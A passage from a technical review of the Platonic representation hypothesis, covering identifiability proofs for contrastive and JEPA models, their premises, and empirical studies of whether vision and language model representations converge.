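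so $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. For any other event $a$, equal inner products give $N^\top f(a)=N'^\top f'(a)$, and hence $f(a)=Qf'(a)$. If the constants differ, the distances still agree, because $c$ cancels:

$$\|f(a)-f(b)\|^2=\mathrm{PMI}(a,a)+\mathrm{PMI}(b,b)-2\,\mathrm{PMI}(a,b).$$

The two models then differ by a rotation or reflection and a shift.

As in metric learning, using one encoder on both sides of the inner product gives a stronger result than linear equivalence. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the conclusion is also stronger than what researchers usually measure. A shared table implies equal distances, but the mutual nearest neighbours score measures only which neighbours two models share.

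*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations can't converge to a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not a representation. This objection applies to the informal claim, but the mathematical version gives a clear target for convergence, a table of numbers that a model's inner products can equal.

### A world with three events

In this example, the only events are rain, thunder and sun. The table gives the probability, in sixteenths, of each pair of events at two moments drawn from the same time window.

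| | rain | thunder | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| thunder | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| sun | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Rain and thunder each make up a quarter of all moments, and sun makes up half. Rain and thunder occur together one time in sixteen, as often as they would by chance, so their PMI is 0. Rain and sun occur together half as often as they would by chance, so their PMI is −0.69. The PMI of an event with itself is 0.69 for rain and for thunder, and 0.41 for sun.

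With $c=0.159$, two dimensions are enough to express this table exactly:

| | Image model | Text model |
|---|---|---|
| rain | $(0.71,\,0.59)$ | $(-0.59,\,0.71)$ |
| thunder | $(0.71,\,-0.59)$ | $(0.59,\,0.71)$ |
| sun | $(-0.75,\,0)$ | $(0,\,-0.75)$ |

A quarter turn takes the first model to the second. In both, rain and thunder are 1.18 apart, and each is 1.58 from sun.

### Do the premises hold?

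If writers use the word "storm" for both rain and thunder, the observations no longer correspond one-to-one with events. The text model then has a two-by-two table, with 6/16 each for storm with storm and sun with sun, and 2/16 for each mixed pair. Storm is 1.48 from sun in the text model, whereas rain and thunder are each still 1.58 from sun in the image model. Losing the distinction merges two points and also changes their distance to the third.

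Huh and colleagues accept that their proof covers only lossless observation. One of their counterexamples is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no picture conveys. They suggest that in such cases, the information the two inputs share limits how far the models can agree. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, add that one image has many valid captions and one caption fits many images, so the premise fails even for ordinary photographs.

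The argument also requires both models to define co-occurring pairs in the same way. In the weather world, for example, if the window is so wide that the two moments are independent, every PMI is zero and all three embeddings coincide. Real image models often treat two crops of one photograph as a positive pair, while text models learn from words in the same passage. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) object in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that the resulting PMI tables may differ between modalities, and even between datasets.

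Huh and colleagues tested this premise on colours. They computed the PMI of colours from 300,000 pairs of pixels at most four pixels apart, and compared the resulting layout with that of 20 colour words in two language models. The layouts look alike, which is encouraging because pixel neighbourhoods and text contexts are so different. But the evidence is a set of plots, and colours vary in only three dimensions.

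A third premise is that the embeddings can express the PMI table. Bangachev and colleagues note that typical representations have at most 4,096 dimensions, while the table covers billions of items, and they know of no evidence that the table's rank is even approximately that low.

Some co-occurrence tables can't be represented by embeddings of any width. If day and night strictly alternate, and the window contains a moment and its two neighbours, two thirds of pairs join day with night. Day and night then co-occur with each other at 4/3 of the chance rate, and each co-occurs with itself at 2/3 of the chance rate. The squared distance between their embeddings would have to be $2\log(2/3)-2\log(4/3)=-1.39$, but a squared distance can't be negative.

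Huh and colleagues prove that suitable embeddings exist if the world is smooth enough, but their condition is severe. With 1,000 equally common events, if the least related pair occurs together at 0.5 times the chance rate, every other pair of different events must occur together at less than 0.504 times the chance rate. They call the condition somewhat strict and note that it is sufficient but not necessary. The weather table, for instance, violates it and still has exact embeddings.

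Finally, the argument requires training to reach the optimum exactly, and small errors in the predictions can accompany large differences between representations. Many contrastive models also learn a *temperature*, a number that divides every score. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (2025) examines a finite set of matched pairs with a learned temperature and bias. The global minima are all the arrangements in which no mismatched pair has a higher inner product than any matched pair. Arrangements with quite different distances meet this condition, so two models could both reach the minimum without their representations being rotations of each other.

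The argument also does not cover most of the models that motivated it. A next-token language model has separate embeddings and unembeddings, so even a perfect model's representations are identifiable only up to a linear map.

### Why linear identifiability does not bridge the gap

The proof of linear identifiability begins by equating two models' log ratios for each pair $(x,y)$ of an input and an output. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens given a text, and an image model might assign them to patches given other patches. The two models have no pair $(x,y)$ in common, so this step can't be carried out.

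Huh and colleagues connect the two modalities by assuming that observation is one-to-one, which lets them relabel every image and every sentence with the event that produced it. Both models then score the same pairs of events, and the theorem's algebra applies. The algebra is sound, so the conclusion depends on whether a common list of events exists and whether both models learn the same statistics for those events.

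### One rotation for images and captions

The theorem does apply to two models that each match images to text, because they have the same inputs and outputs. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is one such model. It has an encoder $f$ for images and an encoder $g$ for captions, and training raises $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ when $y$ is the caption of $x$. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences for pairs of these models.

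Models with different training data can sometimes have the same optimum. The best score is again a constant plus the PMI, this time between an image and a caption. Suppose that each developer filters a common source of pairs, giving image $x$ the weight $u(x)$ and caption $y$ the weight $v(y)$, so that the filtered pairs have probabilities proportional to $u(x)v(y)P(x,y)$. If the average weight of an image's captions is the same for every image, and the average weight of a caption's images is the same for every caption, then the filtered images have probabilities proportional to $u(x)P(x)$ and the filtered captions to $v(y)P(y)$. The weights then cancel in the PMI, so filtering changes it only by a constant.

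Removing blurry photographs might come close to meeting this condition, but removing non-English captions wouldn't, because photographs of Paris would lose more captions than photographs of Chicago.

Now suppose that two models of width $m$ give every image and caption the same score, so $f(x)\cdot g(y)=f'(x)\cdot g'(y)$. If the image vectors and the caption vectors each span the space, the proof of linear identifiability carries over and gives

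$$f(x)=Af'(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(y)=A^{-\top}g'(y).$$

One matrix therefore governs both sides.

These encoders scale every vector to length 1, so, as with normalised language models, $A$ must be a rotation or reflection if the images are varied enough. Two images may not be enough. For example, let $m=2$, and let $A$ leave $(1,0)$ fixed but send $(0,1)$ to $(0.5,0.87)$. Both vectors keep length 1, although the angle between them shrinks from 90 to 60 degrees. A third image at $(0.71,0.71)$ exposes the distortion, because $A$ stretches its vector to length 1.22. A rotation or reflection equals its own inverse transpose, so

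$$f(x)=Af'(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(y)=Ag'(y).$$

A rotation fitted only on images should therefore align the captions too. This is far from obvious, because each model places image and caption vectors in separate regions of its space, a separation called the *modality gap*.

Gupta and colleagues tested the prediction on three pairs of models. One pair was OpenAI's CLIP and a CLIP trained on the public LAION dataset, and the other two paired a larger CLIP with SigLIP and with FLAVA. On photographs of pets, a rotation fitted on images raised the average cosine similarity between the two models' vectors for the same image from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9. The same rotation sharply raised the cosine similarity between their vectors for the same caption. Images from 10 to 15 classes were enough to fit the rotation, and one fitted on pets also worked on Caltech-101, a set of photographs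 of varied objects.

These results are good evidence for the theory because Gupta and colleagues also checked its premise: they measured the scores between images and captions and found that the models roughly agreed on them. The match is still approximate, since two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.85 are 0.55 apart. Before fitting the map, they centred the image and caption vectors separately, so the full map is one rotation plus a shift for each modality. Without centring, the cosines were lower but the map matched classes about as well.

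Filtering could explain part of the shift. If filtering fails the condition on average weights, each score gains a term that depends only on the image and another that depends only on the caption, and the relation between the models becomes affine.

More flexible maps fitted the images better than a rotation did but transferred poorly to captions. The theory predicts this poor transfer when a general linear map is applied to captions unchanged, because the correct map for captions is the inverse transpose. A fair test of the linear theorem would fit $A$ on images and apply $A^{-\top}$ to captions.

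### Positive pairs from the same scene

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves convergence between modalities without requiring the embeddings to express the whole PMI table. A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) trains an encoder to give two views of the same thing similar vectors, with an extra loss term to stop all vectors from becoming equal. The paper analyses a version that makes the two views' vectors as close as possible while keeping the coordinates uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1.

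The argument also depends on the assumptions that the world is finite, that observation loses no information, and that the positive pairs are the same in every modality. Under these assumptions, every modality has the same training problem when it is written in terms of events. If the solution to that problem is unique up to rotation, the representations learned from different modalities are the same up to rotation.

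We find the solution by dividing each entry $P(a,b)$ of the co-occurrence table by $\sqrt{P(a)P(b)}$ and computing the eigenvalues. In the weather world they are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The eigenvalue 1 belongs to a constant coordinate, which the constraint excludes. An encoder with $m=1$ learns the coordinate for 0.5, which puts rain and thunder at −1 and sun at 1. With $m=2$ it also learns the coordinate for 0.25, so rain is at $(-1,1.41)$, thunder at $(-1,-1.41)$ and sun at $(1,0)$. A narrow encoder therefore keeps only the strongest pattern. Day and night, which have no PMI embedding, get the values 1 and −1.

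The solution is unique if there is a gap between the last eigenvalue the encoder keeps and the first it drops. The gap also limits the damage when the modalities' positive pairs differ. After the best rotation, the root-mean-square distance between the two embeddings is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2m}}{\delta}\,\|K-K'\|,$$

where $K$ and $K'$ are the two normalised tables, $\delta$ is the gap in the second, and $\|K-K'\|$ is the largest singular value of their difference. In the weather world with $m=1$, the gap is 0.25, so a difference of 0.05 between the tables allows an error of up to 0.57. In 300 simulated worlds, the error never exceeded 18% of a slightly sharper bound. The bound assumes that both encoders reach their optimum, so it covers differences in the data but not in training.

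Balestriero and LeCun also allow each observation to contain details that the other modality lacks, such as a caption's wording or a photograph's viewpoint. Two fragments of one caption share its wording as well as the scene, unlike two captions written by different people. An encoder trained on fragments can therefore use some of its dimensions for wording, which no rotation can match to an image. Balestriero and LeCun trained the same text encoder both ways and compared it with DINOv2, an image model. Using a single rotation between the two models' representations, the encoder trained on pairs of captions retrieved the right caption for 24.6% of 1,000 images, compared with 13.3% for the encoder trained on fragments.

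This supports the claim that the choice of positive pairs matters. However, DINOv2 learns from crops of one photograph, and next-token predictors learn from a text and its continuation. The models in the original evidence for the hypothesis therefore don't meet the theorem's conditions. Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness only for the constraint on means and variances, and assume uniqueness for the stronger constraint they use in their experiments.

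### Agreement produced by gradient noise

A proof of agreement between deep linear networks relies on the training method rather than a shared optimum. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) first published the theorem, and *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) explains it in detail. In the theorem, two networks made only of matrices learn to predict the same noisy labels. Their inputs differ by an invertible linear map, which stands in for the difference between images and text. After training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights from small random batches, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other up to rotation and scaling.

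Most networks with the lowest loss don't match in this way, because a network can stretch a hidden layer and undo the change in the next one. SGD removes this freedom because, to a first approximation, it also penalises large gradients. If you multiply a hidden neuron's output by $s$ and divide its outgoing weights by $s$, the squared gradients of its incoming and outgoing weights change to $\alpha/s^2$ and $\beta s^2$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their original values. Their sum is smallest when $s^4=\alpha/\beta$. Across all the directions in a layer, the same penalty fixes the representation up to rotation. Braun and colleagues reached a similar result by adding noise to the weights.

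This is a shared bias in the sense used earlier for language models. Ziyin and Chuang show that the result fails with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, and when the two networks learn transformed versions of the labels. It also fails if each input contains information of its own that the labels depend on. Bangachev and colleagues add that if all layers match up to rotation and scaling, the network is equivalent to one with a single layer, so we can learn little from the theorem about depth or architecture.

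### Shared attributes instead of shared distances

Bangachev and colleagues propose a statistical model in which distances between objects need not agree across networks. Each object has a few attributes from a long list, and a network represents the object as a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular attribute vectors, plus noise. All networks share the list of attributes, but each has its own weights and vectors.

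Under this model, if the noise is small, two objects that share enough attributes have a high inner product in every network, but the exact value depends on the weights. An object can therefore have the same neighbours in different networks but at different distances, which fits the pattern Gröger and colleagues found after correcting similarity scores for chance.

The model also predicts less noise for things that are common in the training data. When Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models, agreement was higher for frequent English words. Disagreement fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of a word's frequency, which is how the error of an average shrinks as the number of examples grows. But the model assumes that all networks use the same attributes, and does not explain why a network trained on images and one trained on text should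 do so.

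## The evidence on convergence between vision and language models

A vision model and a language model take different inputs, so comparing them requires images paired with text. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. They ran the images through a vision model and the captions through a language model, and scored each pair of models by mutual nearest neighbours. For a photograph of a lighthouse, this means comparing the ten images closest to it in the vision model with the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model. For each pair of models, they reported the highest score between any layer of one and any layer of the other.

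Language models that predicted web text better had higher alignment scores with vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Stronger vision models also scored higher. CLIP's image encoders, which learn from captions, scored higher than the other vision models, but their scores fell after further training to classify images.

The scores were low in absolute terms. The highest was about 0.16, so even the best-matched pair of models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten, though chance would give only 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

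If better models are closer to a shared optimum, vision and language representations should become more similar as models improve. The same trend is expected if the similarity comes from statistics shared by images and text. For example, a photograph of a lighthouse and its caption both reveal what kind of thing it is, and better models of either type may capture such categories more reliably, even if their representations differ in other ways.

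### Correcting for model size

Better language models also tend to be wider and deeper, which can raise a similarity score by chance. For example, if two unrelated models spread their vectors evenly in every direction, widening one from 1,024 to 8,192 dimensions can raise linear CKA from about 0.50 to 0.67 on 1,024 inputs. Real models use some directions much more than others, which usually makes the effect smaller.

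Gröger and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment on 204 pairs of models, correcting every score for chance with their permutation test. They then measured how closely each score tracked the quality of the language model:

| Measure | Correlation with quality, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

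After calibration, the global measures lost most of their trend, but the neighbour measure kept its trend. A version of CKA that counts only very close pairs of inputs showed no alignment. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models' representations increasingly match in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs are. They call this the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis* and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since representations that matched in all distances would also match in neighbours. Comparisons between video encoders and language models showed the same pattern, but the trend was clear only for the two larger encoders.

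This result counts against the co-occurrence version of the shared-optimum argument, which predicts equal distances. It is much weaker evidence against linear equivalence, because linearly equivalent models can score as dissimilar on both CKA and Procrustes distance. The trend also disappeared under SVCCA, which comes closer to testing for a linear relation but ignores directions with little variance.

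*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the case for the surviving agreement being only local rests on comparing measures that differ in two ways. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore uses a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the points, and counts how many links the two models' trees share. After calibration, all 204 pairs scored above chance, and the scores generally rose with model size.

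However, much of the tree reflects local structure. It always includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and at most two points can share such a link, so at least half of the tree's links join a point to its nearest neighbour. That may be why the new score had such a high rank correlation (0.968) with the mutual nearest-neighbour score.

Their finding about distances is more informative. They gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. When a 10% difference in length cut a link's weight to about 0.39, the average calibrated score fell to 35–39% of its original value for both neighbours and trees. With a rule ten times stricter, it fell below 6% of that value. Stricter rules must lower the score, but they also flattened its rise with model size. Larger models therefore don't seem to be approaching the equal distances that the co-occurrence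 argument predicts.

### Larger collections of images

With only 1,024 images, a point's ten nearest neighbours may not be very near. Koepke and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car. In a small collection, its nearest neighbour in both models may be the only other car. In a large one, the nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose in the vision model and a caption naming the same make of car in the language model, so the neighbours don't match even though both are reasonable.

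They tested this with DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, and OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They searched for neighbours first among 1,024 images and then among up to 15 million.

| Neighbours counted | 1,024 images | 15 million images |
|---|---|---|
| nearest 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| nearest 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| nearest 1% of the collection | stable | stable |

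A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, but many of the remaining matches were near-duplicate images that the researchers had failed to remove. With a million images, better language models no longer scored higher when the researchers counted the ten nearest neighbors, but they did when the researchers counted the nearest 1%. Ten out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the agreement Gröger and colleagues call local is coarse.

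Two models that had reached a shared optimum of the kind Huh and colleagues describe would agree on neighbours in a collection of any size, so these models haven't reached it. But the falling scores don't rule out that they are approaching it, because in a dense collection a small error in one vector is enough to change its ten nearest neighbours. The comparison within one modality is more informative. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections, so the mismatch between modalities is much greater than the mismatch between two models of the same kind.

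To test whether captions leave out too much, Koepke and colleagues used Gemini, Google's model, to write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement between vision and language models rose with caption length but stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. It reached 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured with linear CKA, but only 51–58% with representational similarity analysis, which compares the full ranking of distances. The rankings agreed best when the researchers kept only the three strongest directions in each model.

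They interpret this as agreement on broad categories and disagreement on detail. Some of their figures don't fully fit this interpretation. Within single ImageNet classes, the rankings reached 77–85% of the level for two vision models, compared with 51–58% for all images together. Gemini's output also determined which details the captions mentioned, so a plateau in those captions might not be a limit of language itself.

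The standard neighbour scores fell further when Koepke and colleagues made the pairings more realistic, giving each image up to 11 captions or each caption up to 12 images. They treat this as a flaw in the measure, because an image's nearest neighbour may now be another image with the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbour must still belong to a different image. Scores stayed stable with a version of the measure that adapts the number of neighbours to the local density. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether the models themselves agree.

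### Newer language models

Koepke and colleagues also extended the original trend to 55 language models. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, a line fitted to the 2024 models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' average did. Alignment seemed to level off, even when the researchers left out models trained further after pretraining. On two older measures of language skill, the 2024 line still had some predictive value. The researchers used only DINOv2 vision models, so a limit in the vision models could explain part of the plateau, although four sizes of DINOv2 all gave the same result.

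Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, partly defend the original trend. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model, and correlated alignment with scores on the MMLU knowledge test. The correlation was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy. It was 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, and 0.59 after a language model cut those captions to a tenth of their length. They conclude that the trend persists if captions are clean and informative. With only 21 models, though, the difference between 0.46 and 0.66 could be due to chance.

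Alignment also correlated with scores on a science test (0.73), but not significantly with scores on a mathematics test. This suggests that the models share knowledge of everyday objects, which photographs and captions have in common. Some improvements in a language model may therefore not bring it closer to a vision model. Herbst and colleagues counted ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs for these correlations, so the objection about coarseness still applies.

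On the better caption datasets, DINO models paired with text-embedding models scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. These pairs also scored higher than CLIP, which is trained to place each image close to its own caption, but isn't directly trained to make the image's neighbours match the caption's neighbours.

The identifiability theorem covers only the final layers, and these never gave the highest score. About 100 principal components captured most of the agreement, though the language models had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions. The theorem for models of different widths allows agreement on a subspace, but that subspace must contain everything that affects the predictions, which for a language model is probably the whole space.

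Balestriero and LeCun give a different defence. Their theory predicts close agreement only when both models learn from matching positive pairs, so next-token prediction is a poor test of it. They trained a 109-million-parameter text encoder to give similar vectors to different descriptions of the same web image. On the original Wikipedia benchmark, its agreement score with DINOv2 was 0.184, while the 72-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5 scored 0.154. Encoders of the same size trained on the same texts scored only 0.111 when they learned by next-token prediction and 0.088 when they learned from altered copies of a single text.

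The texts and encoder size were the same, so shared data statistics alone can't explain these differences. The choice of positive pairs mattered, as the shared-optimum argument predicts. They also ran a smaller experiment in which untrained encoders scored no better than chance, which rules out architecture alone as the cause.

But most of the training texts were written by an image captioner that uses CLIP to process images. The text encoder therefore learned from descriptions that already reflected how a vision model represents each image. Training was also somewhat unstable. A run with a different setting for one part of the loss scored only 0.121. Even 0.184 is far from the complete agreement the theorem describes.

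### Images on which models agree

An average over 1,024 images can hide large differences between them. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) rotated the representations of four vision models to match a common average as closely as possible. For each image, they measured how far the four models' vectors lay from that average. They then compared the vision models with language models on the images where the vision models agreed most and on those where they agreed least.

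Vision models aligned up to twice as strongly with language models on images where the vision models agreed with each other as on images where they disagreed. Removing the quarter of images with the most disagreement raised the alignment score for every pair of models, and removing the quarter with the least lowered it.

We would expect this result if some images come closer than others to the one-to-one observation that the shared-optimum argument assumes. A plain photograph of one object can be described in fewer ways than a photograph of a crowded street. But Hosseini and colleagues haven't yet identified what the high-agreement images have in common. If those images show common, easily recognised things, shared data statistics would also explain the result. Two of the four vision models were also versions of CLIP, which is trained on captions, so captions had already influenced the average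 that defined agreement.

### Linear maps between images and text

Shared neighbours are neither necessary nor sufficient for a linear relation, so the direct test is to fit a linear map on some pairs and evaluate it on others. Few studies have done this between modalities, and those below mostly report how useful the map is rather than how much variance it explains.

| Study | Models | Fitted on | Result on new examples |
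|---|---|---|---|
| Balestriero and LeCun | DINOv2 and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) | about 1,000 pairs | right caption first for 13.5% of images |
| Balestriero and LeCun | the same two models | about 30,000 pairs | 24.0% |
| Balestriero and LeCun | DINOv2 and their text encoder with 109 million parameters, trained on the texts of 940 million web images | about 30,000 pairs | 46.4% |
| Murphy and Brostow | 19 image classifiers and 23 language models | about 585 class names | 20–27% of the effect of the model's own direction |

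In the first three rows, the map was a rotation (combined with a projection where the widths differed), and the test was to pick the right caption from 1,000. Guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the scores show that the image and caption vectors are related, but the relation is loose. For one of their text encoders, Balestriero and LeCun report an average cosine of only about 0.3 between a rotated image vector and its caption's vector. At that cosine, predicting the caption's vector by scaling the rotated image vector leaves about 91% of the caption vector's squared length unexplained.

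The agreement was concentrated in a few directions. For an image encoder and a text encoder trained separately, the correlation was 0.70 along the text encoder's first principal direction and had fallen to about 0.1 by the sixtieth. Linear equivalence would require a close match in every direction.

Balestriero and LeCun compared a general linear map with a rotation by using each to caption images, with a caption writer trained only on text. On new images from Flickr, the dataset that supplied the pairs for fitting the maps, the general map scored slightly higher than the rotation (0.531 against 0.504 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions). On COCO, a different dataset, it scored much lower (0.635 against 0.802). The general map seems to have fitted peculiarities of the Flickr pairs. This is consistent with a shared optimum in which distances are the same in both models, but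 it could also mean that 30,000 pairs are too few to fit a general map well.

Murphy and Brostow used classifiers that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered classes without captions or any other text. They computed a direction for each class in the same way as for words in language models, and paired it with a language model's direction for the class's name. They then fitted a map between the paired directions and tested it on 120 classes left out of the fitting.

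Rotating a language model's direction for a class and adding it to an inner layer of a classifier raised the classifier's score for that class in all 437 pairs of models. The average effect was 23% as large as that of the classifier's own direction, or 27% when the best linear map replaced the rotation. For transfer from classifier to language model, the figures were 20% and 23%. About two thirds of the increase in the classifiers also occurred for related classes, so much of what transferred was the general category.

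These classifiers are good evidence that some agreement can arise without paired training. But the classifiers and the language models predict different things, so they don't share an optimum in the theorem's sense. The same method found no such agreement between language models and DINOv2, which has no built-in classes. This weakens the idea that one common representation explains everything, because most of the positive results above used DINOv2 as the vision model.

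Huh and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Merullo and colleagues, in which a single linear projection let a language model answer questions about images encoded by a vision model. This is a form of stitching, so it shows that the language model can use the image vectors but doesn't establish that the two representations are linearly related.

### Matching spaces without pairs

If two representations have nearly the same shape, you may be able to align them without knowing which points correspond. Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and Morris (2025) did this for text-embedding models. Their method, vec2vec, trains a translator to turn one model's vectors into vectors that resemble the other's, and to recover the original vectors when it translates back. It doesn't need any text that both models have processed. But both models embed text, so the result isn't direct evidence about images.

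Error in matching items across modalities can be measured as the fraction of candidates that lie closer to an item than its true match does, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On images and captions from COCO, *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reports an average error of 0.154 over 21 pairs of vision and language models. A simplified version of vec2vec reached 0.223, and CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, reached 0.0006.

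Results for single pairs of models are unreliable. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, found that fits between one vision model and one text model failed in 68 of 105 attempts. They then combined all the vision models into one space and all the text models into another, and fitted a single map between the two. With this method every pair aligned, and the average error fell from 0.1457 to 0.0099. One possible reason is that combining models averages out the differences between them and leaves the structure they share.

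Balestriero and LeCun used an earlier method by Schnaus and colleagues, which matches clusters of points and then refines a rotation. Both their own text encoder and Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, reached an error of 0.018, so about 730 of the 40,504 candidates in the test were closer than the true match. The method found roughly the right region of the space, the same coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues describe.

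A shared optimum would make this kind of matching possible, but clusters can be matched whenever both models separate the same categories and place similar categories near each other. The comparison between training methods also gives mixed evidence. A next-token model trained on the same texts as Balestriero and LeCun's encoder failed in half of its runs, with an average error of 0.287. That fits their theory, since next-token prediction doesn't use matching pairs. But the encoder trained on altered copies of single texts doesn't use them either, and its error was 0.026.
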